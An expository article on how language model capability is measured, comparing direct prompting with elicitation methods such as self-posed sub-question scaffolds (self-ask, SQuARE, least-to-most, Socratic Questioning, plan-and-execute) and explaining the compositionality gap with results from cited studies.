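# Self-posed sub-questions and the measurement of language model capability

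## Measured capability, direct prompting and elicitation

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by writing a continuation of it. Its capability is the range of tasks it can do and how well it can do them. Researchers cannot determine this by inspecting the program, so they give the model tasks and measure the share it gets right. The same model can get different scores depending on whether researchers ask it a hard question directly or set it up to pose and answer smaller questions of its own on the way to an answer.

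Suppose a test asks a model "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and requires it to reply immediately with only the name of an element. It might answer "francium", which is wrong. If the same model is allowed to write its own questions first, it could ask "At what age did Tesla die?", answer 86, then ask "What element has atomic number 86?" and correctly answer radon. Nobody gave it any facts between the two attempts.

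Suppose a model is asked which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, and it answers francium, element 87. It probably subtracted his birth year, 1856, from the year he died, 1943, but Tesla died in January, about six months before his 87th birthday. Most wrong answers are harder to explain. "Gold" could come from not knowing Tesla's age, not knowing the periodic table, or failing to connect the two facts despite knowing both. The compositionality gap measures how often this last failure happens. It is the rate at which a model fails a question although it answers all its sub-questions correctly.

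### The terms

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word such as "age" is usually one token, and a rare name may take several. The model writes one token at a time, computing each in a new pass that uses all the text before it. The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts to write, such as the Tesla question alone or the Tesla question with ten worked examples in front of it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Two hundred questions like the Tesla question, each with one correct element, would make a small benchmark.

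Direct prompting means giving the model the target task alone, with no instruction to break it up. Typing the Tesla question into a chat window is one example. The term describes only what the evaluator does, so the model may still reason before it answers. A stricter test, like the one with "francium" above, requires a no-reasoning answer, which the model must give without first producing any intermediate text, visible or hidden.

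A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, such as "Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon." This might help because, without it, the model has to find both the age and the element in the calculation that leads up to the first token of its answer. If the model writes "86" first, it can read that number when it looks for the element. A reasoning model is one trained to produce a long chain of thought by default; OpenAI's o1 was an early example. Such a model will probably take both steps of the Tesla question without being told to, so direct prompting is a much harsher test for some models than for others.

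A scaffold is the set of prompts, code, tools and control steps that people put around a model to help it do a task. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, described a common kind in which a program repeatedly lets the model choose between using a tool, such as running a command on a computer, and taking a step of reasoning. Other scaffolds divide the work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used two of these on GAIA, a benchmark of 466 tasks for a general assistant that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. In the first scaffold, the model writes a plan without access to any tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. In the second, the model acts as a planner that splits the task into parts, an actor that does them, and a rater that reviews the progress and either signals completion or calls for a revision.

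In a sub-question scaffold, the model itself poses intermediate questions, answers them, and then answers the target question, as it did with Tesla's age. If a person or another model writes the sub-questions, the model under test does only part of the work, because the decomposition was supplied to it.

Scaffolding uses extra tokens. At each step, METR counted the tokens in the prompt plus the tokens the model wrote, so any instructions that a scaffold repeats are counted each time. If the Tesla question and a direct answer take 25 tokens, three calls to the model with 100 tokens of instructions each would take more than 300. Some of any improvement in score may therefore come from the extra computation rather than from the sub-questions themselves.

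Elicitation is the effort, after training, to get a model to perform as well as it can. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques that include prompting a model to decompose its task, giving it access to tools, and choosing the best of several candidate answers. A sub-question scaffold is therefore one elicitation method among many. Some evaluators use the word more broadly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of governments that includes the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan. In its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), elicitation means bringing out a model's abilities to the level that the test's purpose requires, which need not be the upper limit.

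The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a given test set-up and its score under the best set-up known or feasible. If a model scores 40% with direct prompting and 82% under the best known set-up, the gap is 42 percentage points. METR was using the term by 2024 and thought of the gap in "units of 'GPTs'", meaning fractions of the step from one generation of OpenAI's models to the next.

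### Three readings of one score

Suppose that two models, A and B, take the benchmark of two hundred Tesla-like questions under three set-ups. The scores are invented.

| Set-up | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, default settings | 40% | 55% |
| One sub-question scaffold, identical for both | 80% | 60% |
| Best set-up found for each model | 82% | 85% |

Model B looks stronger in the top row, A looks much stronger in the middle row, and the two are close in the bottom row. The marking is correct in all three. B may have phrased its sub-questions in a form that the scaffold's code could not read, and a few days of work on the prompt may have fixed this. A model's elicitation gap depends on the set-up, so the set-up has to be named whenever the gap is given. Under direct prompting the gap is 42 points for A and 30 for B, while under the shared scaffold it is 2 points for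 A and 25 for B.

The rows differ because they measure different things. The top row shows how the bare model performs by default, the middle row shows how a particular model performs with a particular scaffold, and the bottom row estimates the best the model could do under feasible elicitation. Published scores often come without a statement of which of these they represent.

What a model does by default matters to anyone who wants to know what users get when they make no special effort. But there is no neutral default, even if every model gets the same prompt and settings, because the evaluator has to choose how much reasoning to allow and which company's servers to use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because they allow different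 lengths of text. The choice of prompt matters too, since results from a badly suited prompt are weak evidence of what a model could do with a good one. The Network's guide says that answers should be marked the same way for every model, but that evaluators may fit the prompts and settings to each model when they want to learn what it is capable of.

Chat products complicate the default reading further. The company that runs one has usually already added its own instructions and tools to the model, so a customer who only types a question is still using a model with a scaffold.

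Readers of the research literature often cannot recover even the basic settings. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited academic papers that test language models, and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. For the rest, a reader does not know whether the score came from a model that worked through the problem or from one that answered straight away. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about capability, without a statement of how the testers elicited it, is really a claim about a testing configuration. (They also use the phrase "publication elicitation gap" for something different, the distance between the systems that a paper tested and the systems that its readers take it to be about.)

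Most tests of AI agents report what is in the middle row, whether or not their designers intend it. Starace writes that published agent scores conflate what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do, and that a score from a single scaffold is a "scaffold-conditional estimate". If one team tests model A with its preferred scaffold and another tests model B with a different one, the difference between the scores is partly due to the teams' choice of scaffold.

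The amount of work the scaffold does also matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a scale. At one end, the surrounding program takes every step on which success depends, and the model only fills in templates. At the other end, the model does everything, including submitting the result. In between, the program handles the routine steps and the model makes the one decision being tested. In the Tesla question, the scaffold's code could extract "86" and paste it into the next question, or the model could have to carry the number forward itself. Both are sub-question scaffolds, but a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model can combine two facts if the code pastes in the number.

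The bottom row is closest to what people usually mean when they say a model "can" do something. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity is used on a given occasion, as Noam Chomsky did in 1965. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models, using the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because she did not understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be unable to reply in the format a test requires, yet still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. A single result therefore does not prove that a capacity is present or missing, since a model can fail because of the format or arrive at "radon" by luck.

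What counts as feasible elicitation depends on who is attempting it. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users vary widely in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. A lone amateur may be unable to match a score that a government laboratory reached after a month of work on its prompts, while a rich and patient attacker may exceed it.

No one knows whether the best set-up found so far is the best possible. *The Elicitation Game* reports numerous cases in which people have drawn previously hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after the models' release. If someone found a better prompt for A next year, the 82% in the table would rise although the model had not changed. Such a number is therefore best read as a lower bound. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, uses one scaffold and a deliberately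 simple protocol, so it presents its results as a conservative lower bound. Even a lower bound can be too high if the evaluators tuned their prompts on the same questions they used for the final score.

A harder problem is that enough help can supply an ability the model didn't already have. In METR's most elaborate scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second version of the same model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. Reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether the original model had the ability this scaffold displayed, since the chooser began as the same model but was trained on people's ratings. Self-posed sub-questions raise less of this difficulty than most methods because the model gets no outside facts or ready-made plan for the particular question, only an instruction to ask sub-questions before it answers and room to do so.

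If a model scores higher when it poses its own sub-questions, it may already have had an ability that direct prompting missed. The rise might also come from the extra tokens, unintended help from the scaffold's code, or a lenient marking rule. Only careful comparisons can settle which explanation is right, and the answer may differ from one kind of task to another.

The other question is what an evaluator can conclude from a low score on the tests that companies and governments use to judge risk, and how much effort must first go into elicitation. Suppose the two hundred questions had been about breaking into computer networks. An evaluator who only prompted model A directly would report 40%, while a skilled attacker using the same model would get 82% or better.

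## How a model is made to pose and answer its own sub-questions

A sub-question scaffold can be a single instruction in the prompt or a program that calls the model dozens of times. Either way, its designer has to decide where the sub-questions come from, what text is in the model's context while it answers each one, and what makes the model stop asking and answer the target question.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this example: "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" A model has to list the founders, find their capitals and compare how far north they lie. The EU names Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands as its founders. Berlin is slightly further north than Amsterdam, so the answer is Germany.

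### The design choices

The model under test can write the sub-questions itself, or they can come from another source. To supply them, Madhwal and colleagues had a language model draft a decomposition of each question, or translate one that came with the benchmark, and then checked every decomposition by hand. *One More Question is Enough* (2025) describes a separate model trained only to write sub-questions for another model to answer. The best version of this model wrote an average of 1.2 sub-questions per problem, and these helped the answering model more than sub-questions from GPT-4o did.

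A model given sub-questions doesn't have to choose them. Without them, a model that can name every European capital still has to identify that it needs the list of founders first. The difficulty of choosing sub-questions depends on the task. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) paired three sizes of one model family as planner and executor on competition mathematics problems, and found that a larger executor raised the score much more than a larger planner did. For those problems, at least, answering the sub-questions seems to be harder than writing them.

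The model can write all its sub-questions at the start or one at a time. If it writes them all at the start, it has to write the question about the founders' capitals before it has identified the founders. That is harmless here, but in other problems the second question depends on the first answer. *Reason from Future* (2025) objects that methods with a fixed list may produce wrong or insufficient sub-problems, because the model writes them before it has the intermediate results. A middle option is for the model to write a list with gaps and revise it after each round of answers.

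A model can answer each sub-question in the same running text or in a fresh call. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model from the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The model got 85.6% right when it asked and answered everything in one text, and 81.8% when it answered each sub-question in a fresh call that did not contain the original question. It got 79.7% when shown worked examples without any reasoning, so using fresh calls removed more than half of the gain from sub-questions.

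They accepted this drawback because a separate call that contains only a sub-question is less exposed to any hint at a wrong answer in the user's question. Misleading hints lowered accuracy by 16.0 points when the model worked in a single text, but by only 3.6 points with separate calls. But each sub-question must then make sense on its own. "What are their capitals?" can't be answered in a call that doesn't mention the founders, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues had to adjust their worked examples because the model kept writing such sub-questions. *Explicit v.s. Implicit Memory* (2025) avoids the problem by using a separate call for each sub-question and repeating the original question and the list of sub-questions in every call.

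Methods also differ in how much of the earlier work the final step receives. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) delete a reasoning model's chain of thought after each call and pass on only the sub-question and its finished solution, because this gave better results. In the strictest version that Madhwal and colleagues tested, the last call does not include the original question. For example, the model gets a list of capitals and has to pick the northernmost.

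Finally, the process needs a stopping rule. The designer can fix the number of sub-questions, stop at the end of a list, let the model signal that it has enough information, or have it rate its confidence and continue while the rating is low. Many scaffolds also set a hard limit, since the model might otherwise keep posing sub-questions and never answer the original question.

### One prompt: self-ask and SQuARE

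Self-ask (Press et al., 2023) was an early method of this kind. Its prompt contains worked examples that alternate follow-up questions and answers until the final answer appears, and the model continues the pattern. *Graph Neural Network Enhanced Retrieval for Question Answering of LLMs* (2024) uses a version of this prompt with an added instruction to answer directly in five words if no follow-up question is necessary.

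```
text = worked examples + target question
while the model writes another follow-up question:
    the model writes the answer to it
the model writes the final answer
```

The weakness of self-ask is that the model may not ask any follow-up questions. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Self-DC*, tested self-ask on questions about events more recent than the model's training data, with a search engine to answer the follow-ups. A version of GPT-3.5 got 11.2% right with self-ask and 34.2% with direct prompting. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model tended to skip the follow-up questions, so the searches weren't run either. Skipping them can't fully explain the gap, because a model that skips the questions should do about as well as it does with direct prompting. Chain of thought with worked examples scored even lower on the same test, at 9.6%, so the examples may have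 lowered the self-ask score too. With the newer GPT-4o mini, self-ask scored 48.4% and direct prompting 46.4%.

*SQuARE* (Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues, 2025) instructs the model to write exactly N questions based on the target question, answer each briefly, and then answer the target question using what it has learned.

```
prompt = instruction with N + worked examples + passages + target question
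in one reply, the model writes:
    question 1, short answer 1
    ...
    question N, short answer N
    final answer
```

The N questions don't have to be parts of the target question. In one worked example, the target question is which profession Jack Kerouac and the poet Dan Masterson shared. Two of the three sub-questions are about the men's work, but the third, about who founded a writing school named after Kerouac, is irrelevant to the answer. A fixed N makes irrelevant questions likely whenever a problem has fewer than N parts.

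Fleischer and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the much larger GPT-4o. They drew 200 questions from each of three benchmarks: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several articles) and ASQA (ambiguous questions that need a longer answer). In every set-up in the table below, the model received five relevant passages of text with each question. "Rephrasing" means that the model restates the question before answering it. SQuARE used N = 3.

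| Benchmark | Model | Passages only | Chain of thought | Rephrasing | SQuARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3B | 82.0 | 87.5 | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| | Llama 8B | 89.5 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 92.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 92.7 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 3B | 26.0 | 26.5 | 25.0 | 31.5 |
| | Llama 8B | 26.5 | 31.0 | 28.5 | 33.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 45.3 | 46.7 | 47.3 | 46.7 |
| ASQA | Llama 3B | 21.5 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 26.6 |
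| | Llama 8B | 23.1 | 24.8 | 25.5 | 28.8 |
| | GPT-4o | 30.4 | 31.9 | 30.1 | 31.7 |

The size of SQuARE's gain depends heavily on the baseline. On TriviaQA, it scored 29 points higher than Llama 3B without passages, which scored 59.5%, but 22.5 of those points came from the passages. Against chain of thought, SQuARE gained an average of 2.6 points over nine comparisons. With 200 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 3 points, so any one of these gains could easily be chance. SQuARE's improvement in all six comparisons on the Llama models is better evidence. GPT-4o gained 4 points on TriviaQA and nothing on the other two datasets.

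Asking more questions made little difference. For Llama 8B, going from 3 questions to 10 raised the TriviaQA score from 92.5% to 94.0%, left HotpotQA at 33.5% and lowered ASQA from 28.8% to 27.8%. Llama 3B's HotpotQA score fell from 31.5% to 28.0%. If the benefit came simply from writing more text, 10 questions should probably have helped more than 3, although padding could have cancelled the gain.

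The worked examples affected scores far more than N did. Without them, SQuARE's score for Llama 8B on TriviaQA dropped from 92.5% to 72.5%, and chain of thought's dropped from 90.5% to 53.5%. Part of the drop may be a marking problem, because the researchers' code found the final answer by searching for the word "answer", which worked on 99.2% of outputs with examples but only 85% without them.

### Sequential decomposition: least-to-most

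*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) splits problem solving into two stages. The model first breaks the problem into a list of sub-problems without solving them. It then solves them in order, and each prompt contains all the earlier questions and answers. The last item on the list is the original problem, so answering it gives the final answer.

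```
list = model(decomposition examples + target question)
add the target question to the end of list
history = empty
for each question in list:
    answer = model(solving examples + history + question)
    add question and answer to history
return answer
```

The name "least-to-most prompting" comes from educational psychology, where teachers use a graded series of prompts to help a student learn a skill. Zhou and colleagues wanted models to solve problems harder than the worked examples in the prompt. In one test, the model has to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "thinking, machine" gives "ge". The worked examples had two and three words. On lists of twelve words, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family scored 0% with examples that showed only the answers, 31.8% with chain of thought and 74.0% with least-to-most. On a benchmark where the model has to turn commands such as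 "look thrice after jump" into a sequence of actions, least-to-most reached 99.7% and chain of thought 16.2%.

These gains are large, but people did much of the decomposing. Zhou and colleagues' examples show the model exactly how to cut a list of words into shorter lists, and the same method works for every list. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can carry out a long chain of small steps than that it can find the right sub-questions in an unfamiliar problem.

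Least-to-most prompting also dates from a time when models did little reasoning unless a prompt led them to it. Hu and colleagues tried it on a strong reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with 100 very hard competition mathematics problems. The model solved 69.8% when given only the problem and 64.2% with least-to-most. Their own method separates the steps more fully. The model writes an easier, related problem, solves it in a separate call, and then receives that solution along with the original problem. This method scored 72.8%.

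### Recursive questioning: Socratic Questioning

A recursive scaffold has the model break any sub-question that is still too hard into further sub-questions, rather than stopping at a single list. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING*, built one that uses the model's confidence to decide when to do this. At each call, the model answers and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. If the rating is below high, the model writes sub-questions, and the program repeats the procedure on each of them.

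```
solve(question, depth):
    hints = empty
    for turn = 1 to max_turns:
        answer, confidence = model(question + hints)
        if confidence is high, or depth or turn is at its limit:
            return answer
        for each sub-question the model writes:
            result = solve(sub-question, depth + 1)
            add "sub-question + result" to hints, as one statement
```

The top-down pass runs from the target question to simpler and simpler ones, until the model is confident of an answer or reaches the depth limit. The bottom-up pass carries the answers back. The model rewrites each question and its answer as a statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the program adds this as a hint when the model tries the question above it again. (Recursive language models are something different: they call themselves on pieces of a long input.)

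Qi and colleagues tested the scaffold with ChatGPT on mathematics, physics, chemistry and logic questions. It averaged 50.7% with up to three turns, against 45.1% for chain of thought and 46.0% for a majority vote over twenty chains of thought. On the mathematics problems, the score rose from 7.7% with two turns to 11.7% with three, but greater depth tended to lower it. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with their reasoning models. The average score was 3.9 points higher when the model wrote three preparatory problems that all aimed at the target than when it wrote one, but scores fluctuated or fell when each new problem aimed only at the previous one. Sub-questions further from the target seem less likely to have useful answers.

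### Plan-then-execute

A model can also write a plan and then carry it out. The plan's steps may be instructions as well as questions. The simplest form, plan-and-solve, uses one prompt with instructions to understand the problem, devise a plan and then solve the problem step by step (*The Prompt Report*, 2024). A fuller form, plan-and-execute, uses separate calls and can record which steps depend on others.

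```
plan = model("list the steps and what each one needs" + target question)
while steps remain:
    for each step whose inputs are ready:
        result of step = model(step + the results it needs)
return the final answer, built from the results
```

If the plan is a simple chain, this is close to least-to-most. It differs when some steps don't depend on each other. For example, a program could look up the latitudes of Berlin and Amsterdam in parallel calls, and a mistake about one would not affect the other.

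Liu and colleagues compared these forms using GPT-4o mini. On HotpotQA, the model scored 60.3% when it answered directly, 62.1% with plan-and-solve, 63.0% with a chain of separate calls and 65.2% when the plan recorded dependencies. The gap was much wider on a task in which the model writes a story that includes the answers to five trivia questions. There it scored 46.5% directly, 48.8% with plan-and-solve and 64.3% with recorded dependencies. The five answers are unrelated, so the task is easy to divide. On school mathematics, where each step depends on the one before, ordinary chain of thought scored 93.5% and the plan with dependencies scored 90.8%. Across all the benchmarks, the plan with dependencies used about four times as many tokens as the one-call methods.

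### An early mistake in two constructions

Suppose the model believes that Denmark was a founding member of the EU. (It joined in 1973.) Least-to-most might then run as follows.

| Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which countries founded the EU? | Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands |
| What is the capital of each? | Brussels, Copenhagen, Paris, Berlin, Rome, Luxembourg, Amsterdam |
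| Which founding member has the northernmost capital? | Denmark |

Only the first answer contains a mistake, but the other two follow correctly from it, so the final answer is wrong. The last call includes the original question and the list of founders, so the model could detect that Denmark doesn't belong on the list, but no step includes an instruction to check. If the last call contained only the seven capitals, as in the isolated version that Madhwal and colleagues tested, the model could not detect the error.

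Under Socratic Questioning, the model first tries the target question and, say, rates its confidence as medium. It then writes two sub-questions, one about which countries founded the EU and one about how far north the founders' capitals lie. In answering the first, it again lists Denmark as a founder. If it rates this answer below high, it can pose a further sub-question about when Denmark joined, answer 1973, and correct the list on its next turn. The second sub-question gives it another chance to correct the error, because in Qi and colleagues' pseudocode every new sub-question starts with no hints, so the model has to identify the founders again. If it gets them right this time, the two hints will conflict when it returns to the target question, and it may detect that one of them is wrong.

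This method depends on the model having low confidence when its answer is wrong. If it is highly confident in its mistake about Denmark both times, the mistake is passed up to the question above, as it was in the table. Qi and colleagues report that ChatGPT was often overconfident and so asked few sub-questions.

Extra sub-questions can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Asked whether sound travels slightly faster on a hot day or a cold day, the model correctly chose the hot day after two turns, with medium confidence. When allowed a third turn, it collected more hints about humidity and density, one of them false, and changed its answer to "none of these". Another question was what happens to the angular momentum of a spinning object that contracts with no outside torque. The angular momentum stays the same, and the model's first hint, "conservation of angular momentum", was enough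 to answer the question. But a deeper sub-question produced the statement that angular momentum is proportional to rotational speed, which is misleading when the object is changing shape, and the model wrongly concluded that angular momentum increases.

### Neighbouring methods

Unlike self-posed sub-questions, chain of thought doesn't require the model to state a question before each step. The two methods differ little when everything happens in one text. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' single-text version is a chain of thought written as questions and answers. It scored 85.6%, almost the same as the 86.0% that ordinary chain of thought reached on the same questions, so writing the steps as questions did not improve that model's accuracy.

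It can be unclear whether a decomposition is self-posed or supplied. In some of their experiments, Hu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort to solve problems and the same model at high effort to write the preparatory sub-questions. The solver therefore got sub-questions that it might not have found at low effort. If the test is meant to measure the low-effort configuration, these sub-questions count as supplied.

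A model that answers its own sub-questions draws only on what it already knows, unless it also uses retrieval, which supplies facts from outside sources such as web pages or Wikipedia passages. Self-ask has come to include retrieval over time. *IterCOMP* (2026) describes it as a method in which the model answers its own sub-questions, and traces later systems that add retrieval, while the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* covers it in a chapter on search. In Wang and colleagues' Self-DC, the model answers a question from memory when its confidence is high, searches when it is low, and splits the question into sub-questions when it is in between. A higher score from such a system could mean that the model used its knowledge better or that it looked up something it didn't know, and only a record of which sub-questions led to a search can show which happened.

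In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question several times and the program picks one answer, often the most common. Fleischer and colleagues tried a hybrid in which the model wrote its N questions as usual but then had to give the most common answer to those questions as its final answer. With three questions, Llama 8B fell from 92.5% to 81.0% on TriviaQA and from 33.5% to 23.5% on HotpotQA. This is unsurprising, because a majority is informative only if all the answers are attempts at the same question. Different sub-questions can have different correct answers, such as "86" and "radon" for two sub-questions about Tesla, so there may be no most common answer.

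## Knowing the parts and failing the whole

Sub-questions should help most when a model knows the facts a question needs but doesn't put them together. The compositionality gap is how often this happens. Researchers usually measure it on two-hop questions, in which the answer to one sub-question becomes part of another. In the Tesla question, this linking answer is his age at death, 86.

### Counting the failures

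To measure the gap, researchers ask a model the whole question and, separately, each of its sub-questions. The second sub-question already contains the correct answer to the first ("What element has atomic number 86?"), so the model can answer it correctly even if it doesn't know how old Tesla was.

Model A, the invented model from the earlier example, answered 40% of two hundred such questions correctly with direct prompting. Suppose its results break down as follows.

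| | Whole question right | Whole question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sub-questions right | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| At least one sub-question wrong | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

On 90 questions, the model answered both parts correctly but the whole question incorrectly. The overall gap is this number divided by all 200 questions, or 45%. The conditional gap is the same number divided by the 160 questions on which the model answered both parts correctly, or 56%. Both forms are in use, sometimes in the same paper. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines the gap in the overall form but plots it in the conditional form.

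The conditional gap measures how often a model fails to combine facts it knows, while the overall gap measures how much a scaffold could raise its score. Suppose a weaker model, C, knows both parts of only 20 questions and fails 15 of them. Its conditional gap is 75%, which is worse than A's, but its overall gap is only 7.5%. Sub-questions can't help C much because it doesn't know enough of the facts.

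Some algebra makes this limit exact. Let K be the share of questions for which the model knows every part, G the overall gap, and L the share it gets right despite missing a part, through luck or some other route. The direct score D is then

D = K − G + L

A scaffold that combined all the known parts correctly and kept the lucky answers would score K + L, which is G more than D. For model A, this is 80% + 5% = 85%, or 45 points above its direct score. In practice, the scaffold would probably lose most of the lucky answers, because the model would carry a wrong sub-answer into the next step. A score near 80% is therefore more realistic. To score above K + L, a scaffold has to improve the sub-answers, for example by letting the model reason about each one or look it up.

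Accuracy over a whole chain of sub-questions falls quickly as the chain gets longer. If a model gets each sub-question right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four in a row right only 66% of the time. *Omanic* (2026) measured the error rate at each step, averaged over several models. With direct prompting, the models got the fourth step wrong 28.3% of the time when they were given the correct earlier answers, and 33.0% of the time when they had to rely on their own. Most errors at the fourth step therefore seem to arise there rather than carry over from earlier steps.

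### The gap in real models

Press and colleagues, who developed self-ask, documented the gap in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested newer models on 18 tasks, such as going from a book's title to its author's year of birth, or from a word to the Spanish for its opposite. Their prompts contained ten input-output pairs, and the model had to continue the pattern. The table shows the conditional gap over four of the tasks, with 100 examples per task.

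| Model | Type | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | Standard | 72% |
| Llama 3 405B | Standard | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Standard | 74% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Standard | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Standard | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 31% |
| GPT-4o | Standard | 49% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement levelled off. Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) than with 70 billion. Reasoning helped more, but even o4-mini, with up to 2,000 tokens for reasoning, failed nearly a fifth of the questions whose parts it knew. Some of these failures may have nothing to do with combining facts, since the prompt never states its pattern in words and a model could misread it.

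The failure rate depends on the task at least as much as on the model. Llama 3 3B failed 20% to 100% of the combinations whose parts it knew, depending on the task. In *Omanic*'s tests, when models made no mistakes on the sub-questions, they still got only about 60% of the whole questions right with direct prompting, a conditional gap of about 40%.

These tests require a model to recall facts from its training, but a model can fail even when all the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and gave them what may be the simplest possible two-hop question. The prompt gave the birth years of three people. For each of three others, it named one of the first three as born in the same year, and then it asked when one of these others was born. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%, and nearly all the models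 scored within 5 points of that. The 8-billion-parameter transformers (the usual design for language models) reached about 50%, but adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage. None of these models had received the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason, so finished products may do much better.

### Why writing the answer down helps

For each token it writes, a model makes one pass through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. To answer the Tesla question without writing any steps, it has to work out 86 in one layer and use it in a higher layer to find radon. If it stores the fact about element 86 only in lower layers, it has already passed them by the time it has the number. Writing "86" first makes the number available from the bottom layer on later passes.

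In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether the order in which a model's layers store facts explains the failures. They trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model learned the facts but did no better than chance when it had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately. They then trained only the lower layers on the marriages and only the middle layers on the birthplaces, to store the facts in the right order. The model still failed, although this training also weakened its recall of single facts. The order of storage is therefore probably not the only obstacle.

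Zhang, Wang and colleagues identified another obstacle in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) by training small transformers from scratch on symbols. They created 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and linked them at random into 40,000 facts of the form "entity 0, relation 0, entity 1". They trained an eight-layer model on every fact separately and on 273,600 two-hop combinations, but kept 2,000 of the facts out of these combinations.

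The model eventually reached perfect accuracy on new combinations of the facts it had been trained to combine. It also improved when the first fact in a combination was one of the 2,000. But when the second fact was one of them, its accuracy stayed near chance however long it trained, even though it had learned both facts.

Zhang and colleagues traced this failure to the upper layers. By the fifth layer, the model already represented the linking entity. When the researchers replaced that representation with one taken from a different fact, the model usually still answered correctly late in training. When the model learns a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to work out something new from the linking entity. The upper layers had learned to do this for facts that appeared in combinations,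 but for the other 2,000 facts they had mostly just learned to output an answer.

If this explanation is right, sending the linking entity back to the first layer should help. Zhang and colleagues did this by running the same four layers twice, feeding the output of the first pass into the second. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was one of the 2,000, and to 84% when both were. Writing out a linking answer probably helps because it also returns the answer to the layers that can use it as a starting point.

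Because the researchers controlled everything the model saw, neither memory nor an unintended clue can explain these results. The results show that this obstacle can arise, but not that it is what stops a large commercial model. Real training text presents the same fact in many settings, often as a step towards another fact, and large models have many more layers. The double pass also worked on natural-language facts, scoring 79% and 66% in the same two conditions, but the researchers had again trained the model specifically for this task.

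Small experiments sometimes predict the results of larger ones. Allen-Zhu found that a change to the transformer design helped both models with under 100 million parameters on artificial tasks and models with 8 billion parameters trained on web text. However, small transformers with this change learned an artificial multi-hop task almost perfectly when their training included examples of it, while much larger ones trained on web text mostly failed the birth-year question. Small experiments are better evidence of what a network can learn than of what a particular large model has learned.

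Models trained on ordinary text don't always work through the steps in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, examined the internal states of GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. On four-hop questions, they could on average read Llama 3's final answer from a lower layer than the first linking answer, which shouldn't happen if the model takes the hops in sequence. They did not see this on two-hop questions. They suggest that a model recalls many related facts at once and selects among them later, so it can fail by recalling the right fact too weakly or by not selecting it. Among questions whose parts it knew, Llama 3 failed 41% of those with two hops and 59% of those with three or four.

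### Answers without reasoning

Older models could rarely combine facts when they had to answer immediately. On a test built from facts such as ages at death, atomic numbers and prize winners, GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro could correctly answer 60% and 34% on the same test. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

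Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single facts right, so missing knowledge does not explain the failures. It got 96.8% of the whole questions right when it could reason first. Without reasoning, it did worse than the older Claude Opus 4, whose best two-hop score was 31%.

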